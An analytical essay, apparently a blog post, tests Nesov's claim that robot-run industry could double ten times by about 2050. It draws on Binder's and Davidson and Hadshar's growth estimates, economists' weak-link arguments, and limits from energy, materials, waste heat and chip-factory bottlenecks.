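No single company controls robot parts the way ASML controls EUV machines. China has more than 150 humanoid makers. Unitree's five largest suppliers together provided only 22% of the materials it bought in the first nine months of 2025, and none provided more than 5%. But the suppliers are concentrated in China, so a trade war could cut other countries off from them.

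Robot parts are also much less demanding to make than chips. Reducers must be accurate to micrometres and don't need clean rooms, while the finest features of chips are measured in nanometres. Chinese companies have already entered the reducer market and compete on price with the established Japanese makers, but nobody has done the same to ASML. A robot factory can also be built in under a year, as a data centre can, but a chip factory takes longer.

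On the production side, then, Nesov is justified in allowing less time for robots than the compute buildout took. The analogy with that buildout is weaker on demand, because robots won't spread as easily as a chatbot, and it covers only the production of the robots themselves. Once converted, industry still has to match human industry at building compute, and the robots will need the same chip factories and EUV machines that slowed the buildout.

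### Making robots before they pay

The reader who expected early investment in robots was thinking of data centres. Another reader of the Twenty Years post went further, writing that robots are already a profitable $50 billion industry and that optimists expect $2.5 trillion by 2035 without counting on superintelligence. This reader said Nesov seemed to be assuming that investors would miss a trend everyone was predicting.

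Nesov replied that AI data centres also existed before ChatGPT. Spending on them reached its present level only some years after companies could see that each unit made a profit and that the market was large. He expects robots to follow the same pattern, with some production before they are generally useful and much more afterwards. He added that the disagreement is small, because his timeline has robots matching the car industry between 2034 and 2039.

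Events in China support the readers on timing. Factories there can already make far more humanoids than anyone has a use for, and prices are falling. A dancing robot that rented for about $1,500 a day in 2025 now rents for $440 to $600. Lingyi plans to raise the capacity of its Beijing plant from 10,000 robots a year to 500,000 by 2030. Investors valued Unitree at around $50 billion when its shares began trading, though its 2025 revenue was $236 million.

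The sums are still tiny beside the compute buildout, and many founders and investors expect a wave of failures in late 2026 or 2027. Those failures wouldn't necessarily undo the head start. Some analysts told Reuters that China's supply chains would survive the bankruptcies, so the reducer plants and trained workers would still be there when demand returned. But universities and companies that want tour guides won't buy a million humanoids a year. To reach that level by 2030, robots will have to pay for themselves in narrow jobs before general AI can run them. A payback time of 18 months in a garment factory is an early sign that some might.

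## How fast an industry run by robots could double

Nesov assumes, without calculating it, that robot-run industry would double about once a year. Others have estimated the doubling time from data on what existing factories need and produce. Their estimates centre on roughly a year if the robots' owners reinvest everything the industry makes, and on about two years if people consume a large part of it.

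### Why workers limit growth today

If a country doubled its factories without adding workers, it would get much less than twice the output, because many of the new machines would have no one to run them. Binder points out that we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, and that most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. In standard economic theory, a rich country can keep growing only by finding new ideas.

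That changes if factories can build the robots that work in them. Twice as many factories, robots and power plants would produce twice as much, so industry could keep growing by building more of them, even without new science. The speed of growth would then depend on how long industry takes to make another copy of everything it uses.

The doubling time is hard to calculate because industries supply each other in loops. A robot factory needs steel, a steel mill needs machines and electricity, and a power plant needs steel and machines. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables to track these loops. They record what each industry buys from every other, such as how many cents' worth of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by only a couple of percentage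 points.

The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady growth an economy can sustain with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

### An economy with two goods

Imagine an economy that makes only machines and power plants, neither of which ever wears out. Production ties up some of each.

| Capital tied up | For each machine made per year | For each power plant made per year |
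|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power plants | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the economy makes 100 machines and 100 power plants per year, and this occupies 150 machines and 100 power plants. The stock of power plants then grows by 100% a year and the stock of machines by only 67%, so some new power plants will stand idle for lack of machines.

The economy grows faster if it makes about 71 power plants for every 100 machines. This uses 121 machines (50 + 71) and 85 power plants (50 + 35). Both stocks grow at the same rate, 0.83 a year, and no machine or power plant is idle. No other mix can sustain faster growth.

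Let B be the table above and x the list of yearly outputs. Production ties up capital Bx, so growth at rate g takes gBx of new capital a year. If the economy reinvests everything, x = gBx. The best mix of outputs is the one that B scales by its largest eigenvalue without changing the proportions. Here that eigenvalue is 0.5 + √0.5 = 1.207, so g = 1/1.207 = 0.83. Since new capital starts producing at once, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is ln 2/g = 0.69/0.83 years, or about ten months.

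If people consume half of everything and reinvest the other half, the growth rate halves and the doubling time rises to about twenty months.

Delays slow growth too. If new capital takes L years to enter service, the growth rate g satisfies g × e^(gL) = 0.83. A half-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to about 14, and a two-year delay lengthens it to about 22. The two-year delay adds only about a year to each doubling because capital already in service keeps producing in the meantime.

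### Binder's calculation for the United States

In the series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) does the same calculation for 398 American industries. He uses the government's 2017 input-output tables and data on how much equipment and building space each industry has and how fast it wears out. He also counts the roads, water systems and public power plants that private industry relies on. The equation becomes x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where Ax is what industries use up in production and Dx replaces what wears out. Binder assumes that AI and robots do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay the same.

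How fast the industry could double depends on how many hours a week its factories run. Binder expects robot-run industry to fall between wartime operation, in which plants run day and night but stop for maintenance, and a theoretical maximum in which they never stop. Each row in this table adds another cost to those in the rows above it.

| Cost added | Growth per year, wartime hours | Doubling time | Growth per year, no stops | Doubling time |
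|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computing to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Delays before new capital is in use | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

Replacing the workers costs little. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that a server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can do the thinking of about 130 workers. The figure of 130 workers comes from a 2020 estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If each robot cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing, growth at wartime hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.46.

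In his later article, Binder writes that a tenfold increase in these costs would make no significant difference to growth. But it would make each doubling take about seven months longer, which would delay Nesov's date by about six years over ten doublings.

Binder assumes that equipment waits an average of one month before it is in use, and structures six months. Builders add materials gradually, so an average wait of six months corresponds to a construction time of about a year. Most factories now take one to two years to build. If structures waited two years on average, the growth rate at wartime hours would fall from 0.66 to 0.48 per year, leaving aside the extra cost of mining and energy, and the doubling time would rise from about 13 months to 17.

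In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from today's 5% of output to nearly 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robots would make up only 1.4%. Once companies can make robots in large numbers, most of the work of doubling industry would be putting up buildings and making the machines that go in them.

Results are similar for other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them at ordinary working hours, with less detailed data. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures are distorted, doubling times ranged from one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, with an average of 1.3. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says he couldn't find reliable data for China but would expect somewhat faster growth there, because its industry uses more labour.

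### How much of the output goes back into growth

The last row of Binder's table depends more on people's choices than on engineering. He uses a standard formula for how much a society should save, g = (r − ρ)/η, where r is the Von Neumann rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, so if ρ is small, people would want to reinvest between half and nearly all of output.

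Binder's figures imply reinvesting 54–60% of output. Countries now reinvest a much smaller share, but they also have much less reason to save, because extra machines are of little use without extra workers. If the two-good economy reinvested only a fifth of its output, it would take more than four years to double, and ten doublings would take more than forty years.

Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. Suppose two countries start with equal industries that could grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. A government that feared its neighbour would find that hard to accept, and companies competing for a market would face similar pressure.

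Robot-run industry could also grow quickly in a country where most people save little. In the second part of the series, Binder imagines investors putting a fixed share of national income into a separate robot-run industry that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13%, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. Investing less from outside delays the start but doesn't change how fast the industry grows afterwards.

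Nesov's date therefore depends on whether the robots' owners reinvest what the robots produce. The owners would have to keep making machines that make more machines, even though households would pay well for robots to cook and clean.

### The slow first doubling

An economy can't grow at the Von Neumann rate until it has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers. In the second part of his series, Binder calculates how quickly the mix of 71 American industries could change without reducing anyone's consumption.

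Machinery and metals double within months because they start out small. Energy is slower because it is already a large industry and power plants tie up a lot of capital. Everything else needs energy, so Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. With plausible delays and saving rates, energy output takes about four to five years to double for the first time. The next doubling is quicker. For example, with half of national income reinvested and a half-year delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

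Taking apart existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most. People are still using most of them, and much of the rest is housing, which is no help in building factories.

Most of this delay can fit within Nesov's chronology, because his conversion period of three to five years ends at about the time Binder's economy has doubled once. If the change of mix began only after the conversion period, the first of Nesov's ten doublings would take four or five years instead of one, and the bound would move to 2053 or 2054. Binder's second doubling takes 2.3 years, which is still much slower than Nesov's pace.

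Binder's starting point is also generous, since he assumes that AI and robots can do every job from the first day and that investors respond at once. But industry may already have shifted towards making machines by the time general AI arrives, which would shorten the transition.

### Production redesigned for robots

Factories designed for robots could grow faster than the factories of 2017. In the third part of the series, Binder asks how much faster they could grow using only methods that people already have or once had.

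He is most confident about removing what exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. If AI also shortened construction as much as he thinks possible, the growth rate would be 0.88 a year, a doubling in nine or ten months. AI managers might bring average factories closer to the productivity of the best ones. Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. In an economy that doubled every year, output would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so nearly all of that durability would be wasted.

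Older methods might become useful again. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people with a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more machinery. If robot labour is cheap, the old mill is the better choice because it needs less capital per ton of steel. Binder finds that the rate at which the American economy could grow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947, largely because companies replaced workers with machines.

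Combining these changes, Binder estimates a growth rate of one to two a year, or a doubling about every four to eight months. Reinvesting only half would lengthen this to eight to sixteen months. However, the estimate relies on guesses by the AI model Claude, not measurements, for the limits on how cheap and short-lived each kind of equipment could be. Binder also hasn't recalculated how rising mining costs would affect the redesigned factories.

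### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar figure a year earlier in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), using two rougher methods. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added value worth about half of their physical capital, so if they had made only factories and machines, they would have needed about two years to double that capital. Running day and night should more than make up for the cost of robot labour, and good AI management might make production two to four times faster, bringing the doubling time to a year or less.

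The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that works three times as many hours as a person earning $40,000 a year, and is twice as productive per hour, does $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and robots that multiplied this fast would constantly need new factories. Building those factories quickly would also cost more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about one because AI would replace the expensive human engineers.

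The two teams' agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Forethought thanks Binder and a colleague for suggesting the first method. Davidson and Hadshar's appendix is also less definite than their main text, and ends by putting the first doubling times at "a few years". If every doubling took three years, ten doublings would take until 2070.

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to have three stages. In the first, AI tells people how to do physical work, perhaps through cameras and earphones. They think output could then rise about tenfold, with workers twice as productive, firms three times better organised, and twice as many people in manual jobs because AI has taken the office jobs. In the second, robots run factories without people. In the third, very small machines copy themselves in days or weeks, about as fast as fruit flies and rats reproduce.

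Nesov leaves out the first stage. A tenfold rise in that stage would equal more than three of his ten doublings, before robots had done anything. But a tenfold rise looks too optimistic, because better instructions don't give a factory more machines. In Binder's calculation, running every American plant around the clock instead of at ordinary hours slightly more than doubles the growth rate, from 0.61 to 1.38.

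Practice might also speed up growth by making robots cheaper to build. If robots, and the factories and machines needed to make them, cost half as much to build, the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The estimates are about three for the economy as a whole, between one and ten for most industries, and only 0.2 for computer chips, an extreme case. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times for each doubling of the growth rate.

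If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and all ten take less than five and a half years. Even if the first took two years, all ten would take less than eleven years, which is close to Nesov's schedule.

This may be too hopeful. Learning curves measure the total cost of making something, and industry has cut costs largely by using less labour. A robot economy would need to use less capital for each unit of output, but Binder's results suggest that American industry has used more since 1947. AI engineers would have a strong reason to look for methods that save capital and might well reverse the trend, but there is no record yet of how fast they could do it. Davidson and Hadshar add that any kind of equipment with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest.

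### The slowest growth that Nesov can count on

The Von Neumann rate is a maximum, but Nesov's bound needs a minimum that robot-run industry could be relied on to reach. Binder calls his estimate conservative because it leaves out new technology, which would raise the rate. But consumption, delays and tasks that robots can't do would all keep actual growth below the rate he calculates, and he subtracts something only for consumption and delays.

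Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder from Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), makes a related criticism. He thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

This table shows when ten doublings would end at different speeds, if the conversion period ends in 2040, the latest date Nesov's ranges allow.

| Basis for the speed | Doubling time | Ten doublings end in |
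|---|---|---|
| Binder, redesigned production, everything reinvested | 4–8 months | 2043–2047 |
| Binder, no stops, everything reinvested | 9 months | 2047 |
| Nesov's assumption | 1 year | 2050 |
| Binder, wartime hours, everything reinvested | 1.2 years | 2052 |
| Binder, wartime hours, with consumption | 2.2 years | 2062 |
| Growth of 30% a year | 2.6 years | 2066 |
| China's electricity production, 2004–2007 | 5.2 years | 2092 |

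Economists who study AI often call growth of 30% a year or more "explosive". Growth of 30% would be about ten times faster than normal, but still too slow to meet Nesov's date.

The Chinese figure comes from *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, a forum post by an engineer. The post also gives a peak growth rate of 13.2% a year for South Korea's stock of physical capital, which is a doubling every five and a half years. Both countries still needed people to run what they built, so robot-run industry should be able to grow faster. But the only evidence that a whole industrial economy could double every year or two is a calculation, since nobody has seen it happen.

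A doubling time of about two years is easier to defend as a slow case than Nesov's one year. It allows for substantial consumption and ordinary construction times, and it assumes no improvement in technology. At that pace, the bound falls in the early 2060s, slightly later than Nesov's outer limit of 2060.

### The last tasks that need people

The two-year figure still assumes that robots can do everything. Binder replies that freed workers would move to the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still needs a person, that would allow twentyfold growth, or a little over four doublings. The other six doublings would require people to be doing no more than about one task in a thousand by the end.

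Binder expects engineers to automate the remaining tasks along the way, and in Nesov's scenario this seems likely. With twenty times as much compute, a two-month training loop would take about three days, so even slow-learning AI could pick up new jobs quickly. Work that needs a better robot body would take longer to automate, since engineers would still have to build and test the parts.

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti give the best-developed case for slower growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They compare an economy to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. A car factory with unlimited engines but few wheels makes few cars. They measure this with σ, the elasticity of substitution, which describes how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all. If σ is one or more,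 unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. They estimate that σ is 0.3.

If machines did a share s of the economy's work in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). By this formula, if machines did all the work now done by software, about 2% of the economy, output would rise by less than 1%. If they did all thinking work, about a third of the economy, it would rise by 18%. If they did 95% of all tasks, it would rise by a factor of 20^0.43, or about 3.6, far below Binder's twentyfold.

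The gap is smaller than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes everyone stays in their old job. If workers had been spread evenly over all the tasks and then all moved to the last 5%, they would do twenty times as much of that work, and total output would rise by a further factor of twenty. Binder's reply is sound on this point, even though it assumes the worst value of σ, zero.

The increase in workers per task depends on what counts as a task. Jones and Tonetti estimate, by questioning ChatGPT, that machines already did 81% of all tasks in 2023. If people still had to do 5% of all tasks, the workforce would go from doing 19% of them to 5%, which is less than a fourfold increase in workers per task. Binder's twentyfold increase requires that people keep only one in 20 of the tasks they do now. Workers would also need to be able to switch tasks, and a former accountant can't quickly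 become a specialist in repairing chip-making machines.

Many of the tasks that economists expect to stay human have little to do with industry. Jones and Tonetti mention calming a dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. A shortage of people for such work could hold down living standards, but it wouldn't stop robots from making machine tools. Their example of rewiring a renovated building is closer to the work robots would have to do in Nesov's scenario, but robots could avoid it by putting up new buildings designed for easy wiring.

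### Why economists expect slower growth

Jones and Tonetti also project that American growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth in their model approaches 10% a year by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth starts slowly because the vast majority of weak links must be automated before it accelerates.

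Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to these weak links. Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine.

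In Jones and Tonetti's own model, once machines do every task, output grows in proportion to capital, as in Binder's calculation, and growth explodes. Their slow forecasts are therefore mainly evidence against Nesov's earlier premise that robots will be useful for most kinds of work by 2034, and weaker evidence about how fast robot-run industry would double after that.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists to imagine that by 2030 robots could do every task in autonomous factories. The median economist still forecast growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050, a rate at which an economy takes twenty years to double. Binder says economists usually avoid the question by denying that AI will become so capable. That explanation fits this survey less well, because although the economists gave the scenario only a 14% chance, they forecast growth on the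 assumption that it happened.

Part of the difference may be that the economists were forecasting GDP, which values output at market prices. If robots made manufactured goods very cheap, those goods would count for less in GDP, while care and teaching by people would count for more. Physical production could then grow much faster than GDP. The economists may also expect laws or weak demand to slow the growth of industry run by robots.

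In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu review the objections and complain that critics often point to physical limits or scarce resources without calculating how much growth those limits would still allow. They consider explosive growth plausible, but think the evidence doesn't justify high confidence in it. That is a problem for Nesov, because his bound needs high confidence. Critics can undermine it just by showing that a five-year doubling time can't be ruled out.

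### Slow adoption and demand

New technologies usually take years to spread. Binder treats this as a minor delay and adds that AI adoption may not be very slow. People took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, and he expects AI workers to fit into companies much as newly arrived skilled workers would.

Nesov's date depends on whether a delay happens once or recurs. If companies wait three years before they trust robots, the bound moves three years later. If every doubling takes three months longer because each new factory has to wait for a site and a grid connection, ten doublings take two and a half years longer. Recurring delays could also get worse as industry grows, because in the tenth doubling robots would have to add about 500 times the robot-run industry's starting capacity in a single year.

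Continued doubling also requires demand for the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production. Consumer demand could therefore support the first three or four doublings, and perhaps more if people developed expensive new tastes. After that, growth would depend increasingly on companies and governments that wanted far more computing power, or far larger armies, than anyone has now.

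## Energy, materials and chips for a thousandfold expansion

Ten doublings would make robot-run industry a thousand times larger. Whether Earth could support that growth depends on which parts of industry have to grow. Nesov's argument requires a thousand times more compute. Computing uses a very small part of the world's energy today, so it could grow a thousandfold without the rest of industry growing nearly as much.

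### A thousand times more industry

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (TW), and a thousand times as much would be 18 petawatts (PW), or 18,000 TW. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure for current energy, putting total supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or an average of 19 TW.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would produce 6 PW, a third of what a thousandfold expansion needs. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and he assumes panels turn about 40 of those into electricity. At that output, industry could double about eight times from its current size before panels covered all the land, leaving none for farms or cities.

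Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) more optimistically estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy uses now (*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*). But that would be 54 PW, nearly half of all the sunlight the planet absorbs. Binder's design would produce only about 20 PW, even if panels also covered the oceans and worked as well there as on land.

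Nesov's argument may not require all of present industry to grow a thousandfold. In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, he counts the ten doublings from when robot-run industry matches "a sufficient fraction" of human industry. If robot-run industry used a tenth of today's energy at that point, a thousandfold expansion would raise its power use to 1.8 PW, which would still require solar panels on 30% of all land.

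### A thousand times more compute

Suppose the world has 200 gigawatts of AI chips when the doublings begin. That is about one year's output from the EUV machines expected by 2030. If chips got no more efficient, a thousand times as many would need 200 terawatts, about eleven times humanity's present energy use. Binder's panels could supply that from 5 million square kilometres, or about 3% of all land.

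If AI used half of all energy by then, the total supply would have to grow about 22-fold, or four and a half doublings. Chips would still have to double every year for ten years, but each doubling of the energy supply could take more than two years. The rest of industry might need to grow somewhat more than 22-fold, because a watt of AI chips costs far more to build than a watt of most other equipment.

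The starting stock of chips could easily be larger. If factories made 200 GW of chips a year and each chip stayed in use for five years, the chips in use would draw 1 TW. A thousand times that is 1 PW, which would require solar panels on a sixth of all land.

AI uses much less than this now. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts. Cooling, networking and other equipment account for more than half of that, which leaves 12 gigawatts for the chips, close to the figure of 10 given earlier for chips in use. Average consumption is lower because chips don't always run at full power. The research firm Gartner expects data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, 31% of it for AI servers, according to IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026). AI servers would then use an average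 of 20 gigawatts, about a thousandth of the world's energy use.

A stock of 200 gigawatts is therefore seven to ten times what exists today, and more than forecasters expect by 2030. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours that year, an average of 108 gigawatts. The agency reports that slow grid connections and equipment shortages make faster growth less likely in the next few years.

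Better chips would reduce the energy needed. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that current kinds of chip could eventually do about 200 times as much calculation per joule, which would cut the 200 TW to 1 TW. Physics allows much larger gains. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If one step of arithmetic erases about ten bits, chips could reach at most 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, three million times what they achieve today.

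Nesov doubts that chips will improve much more. Even if computation per watt kept rising by 40% a year, a tenfold gain would take seven years, and it would reduce the power required from 200 TW to about what humanity uses now. Either amount is large, but the land needed for solar panels would not prevent a thousandfold increase in compute.

### Energy payback time

Industry also has to build the power supply quickly enough. Energy payback time is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. If making a solar panel takes 100 megajoules and the panel produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days, so each panel can supply the energy for at most a tenth of a new panel per day. In general, if T is the payback time, the growth rate cannot exceed 1/T, even if energy is the only constraint.

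Binder calculates payback times from the same American data as before, for factories that run wartime hours and have no facilities for human workers. With today's mix of fuels, power plants pay back their energy in about a month, and the whole economy could grow at 1.15 a year if it reinvested everything. If industry ran entirely on electricity from present-day solar farms, the payback time would be 1.6 years. That alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, and other costs would reduce it to 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months.

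Nesov's assumption of one year per doubling is too fast for such an economy. Ten doublings would take it over 14 years, which moves the bound from 2050 to 2054. If people consumed half of the output, the doublings would take 29 years and the bound would move to 2069. If AI takes half the energy supply, though, energy has to double only four and a half times, and 13 years is enough even with half of output consumed.

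Solar farms could recover the energy used to build them much sooner if engineers prioritized speed over durability. A solar farm now lasts about 25 years, and much of the material in its panels is there to survive the weather for that long. In an industry that doubles every few months, a panel only needs to last one year. With help from the AI model Claude, Binder designed a panel that resembles the plastic sheeting farmers lay over soil. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and steel staples hold it to the ground. Two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, capture sunlight, and batteries made of iron ore store energy for the night.

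With storage and a power line 1,000 kilometres long, this system pays back its energy in about ten days. That figure leaves out the factories that make it. Normally a factory spreads the energy spent on its own construction over decades of output, but in a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have made little so far. Binder's estimates for each step of production add up to an equation for the daily growth rate g:

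10.4g + 154g² = 1

The first term is the energy that goes directly into the system, and the second is the energy that goes into the factories. Solving the equation gives g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Construction delays lengthen this to 16 days. If the factories tied up as much capital as today's do, the doubling time would be about a month, not counting any delays.

This is the fastest that the energy supply could grow, but Nesov needs a rate he can rely on. Nobody has built the design, and some of its parts are unproven. A catalyst in the battery has to last a year, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours. But even if the payback time were ten times Binder's estimate, it would be only about 100 days, far shorter than that of present-day solar farms. Energy is therefore unlikely to limit industry to doubling once every several years, once engineers design solar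 farms to be cheap and short-lived.

### Oil, copper and other scarce materials

Robot-run industry would have to stop depending on oil early. According to *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, the world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that about 500 billion went into building the factories, roads and other capital that exist today. Doubling that capital would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including ordinary fuel use during construction. Growing it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than is left. Natural gas could support eight- to tenfold growth, or about three doublings. Coal could support much more, but burning it would do enormous damage to the climate.

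Most of the metal ever mined is still in use, unlike fuel, so doubling the world's capital would take about as much copper as people have mined in all of history, some 800 million tonnes. Binder finds this manageable for the first few doublings, although the ore gets poorer. Typical copper ore contained 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Supplying a tenfold larger economy would lower that to about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

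Aluminium is the main substitute for copper. For the same current, an aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one but weighs half as much, and motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger. The strong magnets in robot motors are harder to replace. They often contain dysprosium, a rare earth that miners can obtain only by digging up 50 to 100 times its mass in other rare earths. Magnets made without rare earths are about a tenth as strong by the usual measure.

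In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder argued that scarce materials are not a hard barrier, but his detailed estimates stop at a tenfold larger economy. A thousandfold expansion of all industry would take 800 billion tonnes of copper, while the world's total resources, including undiscovered deposits, are perhaps 5 to 6 billion tonnes. People mine about 2.5 billion tonnes of iron ore a year, and at a thousand times that rate the 800 billion tonnes of known ore would last about four months. Iron is common enough in ordinary rock that industry could turn to poorer sources, but extracting it would take much more energy.

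A thousandfold increase in compute is much less demanding. This table scales the materials in Binder's solar design to 200 TW and compares them with the amounts needed to cover all land. Reserves are the deposits that companies could profitably mine today.

| Element | Needed for 200 TW (million tonnes) | Needed for 6 PW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.6 | 18 | 0.19 or less |
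| Iodine | 18 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 2.5 | 74 | 6 |
| Nickel | 52 | 1,546 | 140 |
| Copper | 177 | 5,269 | 980 |
| Iron | 5,500 | 164,000 | 87,000 |

At 200 TW, caesium and iodine are the only materials in the table for which demand would exceed known reserves. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks other designs could do without caesium. But the panels last only a year, so industry would also have to recycle nearly all of these materials. The table doesn't include the metals in the chips, data centres and robots.

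Exploration and feasibility studies for a new mine typically take more than a decade, planning and permits nearly two years, and construction about two and a half. Industry can still grow quickly, because companies can open many mines at once. If a mine takes three years to build and industry doubles every year, companies must start building mines for an industry eight times its present size. That ties up a lot of capital early, but mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain for investment goods.

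Exploration is harder to do in advance. If it kept taking ten years, all ten doublings would have to rely on deposits already known at the start. Robots could survey and drill far more ground than geologists do now, which should help with ordinary ores, but the amount of copper in the ground would still limit how much they could find.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith calculate that if energy demand grew by 15% a year, this heat would bring the planet's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years, according to *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post describing their paper. People would die long before that, so a lower temperature is a more useful limit.

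The same heat balance gives the expected warming from a thousandfold expansion. The Earth absorbs about 121 PW of sunlight, and its temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it radiates. If nuclear plants added 18 PW, the Earth would have to radiate 15% more heat and would warm by about 10 °C. If they added only the 200 TW for compute, it would warm by about 0.1 °C. This simple model leaves out clouds, ice and other parts of the climate that could increase the warming.

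Solar power adds less heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Panels cause extra warming only if they are darker than what they cover, as they would be in a bright desert. Heat therefore rules out a thousandfold expansion of all industry on nuclear power, but not the thousandfold increase in compute.

### Why averages can hide a chip shortage

Earth has enough energy and materials for Nesov's compute, so the harder question is whether robots could make the chips. In the comments on Binder's first post, a reader suggested that leading-edge chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year. Binder replied that chip production is too small a share of all capital to matter much, and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by starting more production earlier. He added that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that a larger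 sector might be hiding the problem. The reader answered that chips might become the obstacle at the fourth doubling, even if not at the first.

Binder's tables could hide it in several ways. He has separate figures for what 398 industries buy from each other, but his data on the equipment they own cover only about 70 broader groups, so a factory for advanced chips gets the same ratio of equipment to output as makers of much simpler electronics. He assumes one average delay of about a month for all equipment, but an EUV machine takes most of a year to assemble and install. His data also describe the United States in 2017, while EUV machines come from the Netherlands and most leading chips from Taiwan.

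Measuring everything in money can also hide bottlenecks. If a data centre needs a part that only one company can make, and the part costs a thousandth of the data centre's price, it appears in the tables as a trivial expense, even though nobody can finish the data centre without it. Binder's payback time of ten days for computing means only that building more computers takes little computing. It doesn't show how long production takes, and a single batch of wafers can take months to pass through a factory.

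By his fourth post, Binder is more cautious, writing that robots, vehicles and chips need much longer supply chains than solar farms and could plausibly limit growth more than energy does. He needs chips only to control the robots, and he assumes that robots need few of them. Chip supply is a bigger problem for Nesov, because chips are what his industrial explosion has to produce.

### What a chip factory needs

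An engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States describes the obstacles to faster chip manufacturing in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. A leading-edge factory costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It contains hundreds or thousands of specialised machines, and each wafer goes through thousands of steps. Dust ruins the circuits, so a cubic foot of air may contain no more than 10 to 100 particles half a micrometre or larger.

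Each EUV machine weighs 180 tonnes and costs about $300 million. Assembling one takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the chip factory, and customers order 12 to 18 months ahead. Even if AI did all of ASML's design and planning, ASML's suppliers would still need time to expand.

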